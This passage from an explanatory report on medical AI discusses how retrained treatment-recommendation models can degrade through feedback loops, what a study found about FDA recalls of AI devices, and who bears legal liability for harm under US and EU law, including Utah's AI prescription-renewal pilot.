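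Adding treatment as an input doesn't fully solve this. During the first year every high-risk patient took the drug, so the new records contain no untreated high-risk patients from whom a model could learn the risk without it. The software caused this failure of overlap. Diagnostic models can deteriorate in a similar way. If doctors order the reference test only for patients whom the model flags, the records show the cases it misses as disease-free, and the retrained model learns to keep missing them.

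Developers can limit the damage by keeping the older data and recording what each version advised. Data from patients for whom the software's advice was randomly withheld are especially valuable, because doctors chose their treatment without it. Developers should also run each new version alongside the old one, without showing doctors its advice, and investigate any group of patients whose recommended treatment changes. Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes feeding clinical outcomes back into training but does not explain how the company would separate a drug's effect from the risk of the patients who received it.

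The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible. In the US, a company can ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA also wants to finalise its guidance in the 2027 fiscal year on managing AI devices over their lifetime.

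### Recalls of AI devices

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. They followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation.

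| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but much of this difference may have other causes. After adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that 4.9% of typical devices without a study would be recalled within a year, compared with 3.7% of those with one, and both estimates were very uncertain. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39 (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). They counted this as evidence of higher risk because they used a lenient standard, an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

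The kind of product mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Safety reports also described problems with how people used 31 devices, and companies recalled 12 of those devices. The reports do not establish that these problems caused the recalls, but they support testing how people use a device as well as how accurate it is.

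A low recall rate for standalone software is not strong evidence that it is safe, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company can correct it. A cracked part or a frozen screen is obvious, but if a treatment recommender slightly raises the death rate among patients who were already very ill, each death will look like the result of the disease.

### Who answers for harm

A doctor who follows bad advice from software remains responsible for the decision. In malpractice cases, US courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation. An oncologist who prescribes a PARP inhibitor to a woman whose blood counts make the drug unsafe cannot escape a claim by showing that software recommended it.

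A doctor who rejects good advice is not necessarily negligent. The patient would have to show that a competent doctor would have given the recommended treatment, and that going without it caused the harm. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to stay close to usual care whatever the software recommends, which limits how much the software could improve care. This could change if consulting such software becomes part of usual care.

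A patient can also sue the hospital, for example for failing to maintain the software or train its staff, or sue the company that made the software. Claims against companies are less predictable, because US courts have not consistently treated software as a product and a company can argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. FDA clearance through the 510(k) route generally does not block such claims. But the patient still has to prove that the other treatment, whose outcome nobody observed, would probably have worked better.

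When the AI prescribes without a doctor, there is no prescribing doctor for patients to sue, as they usually would. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company then takes on a prescribing doctor's responsibility, because hardly anyone has asked the courts to decide. Doctronic says its AI is covered by a malpractice policy. Utah's contract leaves patients' right to sue intact, but it protects the physician whose name appears on an AI-issued renewal from certain state disciplinary action if they had no direct contact with the patient.

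The EU has done more to settle when the company is liable. Under a revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and a company can be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The new rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. National law still governs claims against doctors, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.
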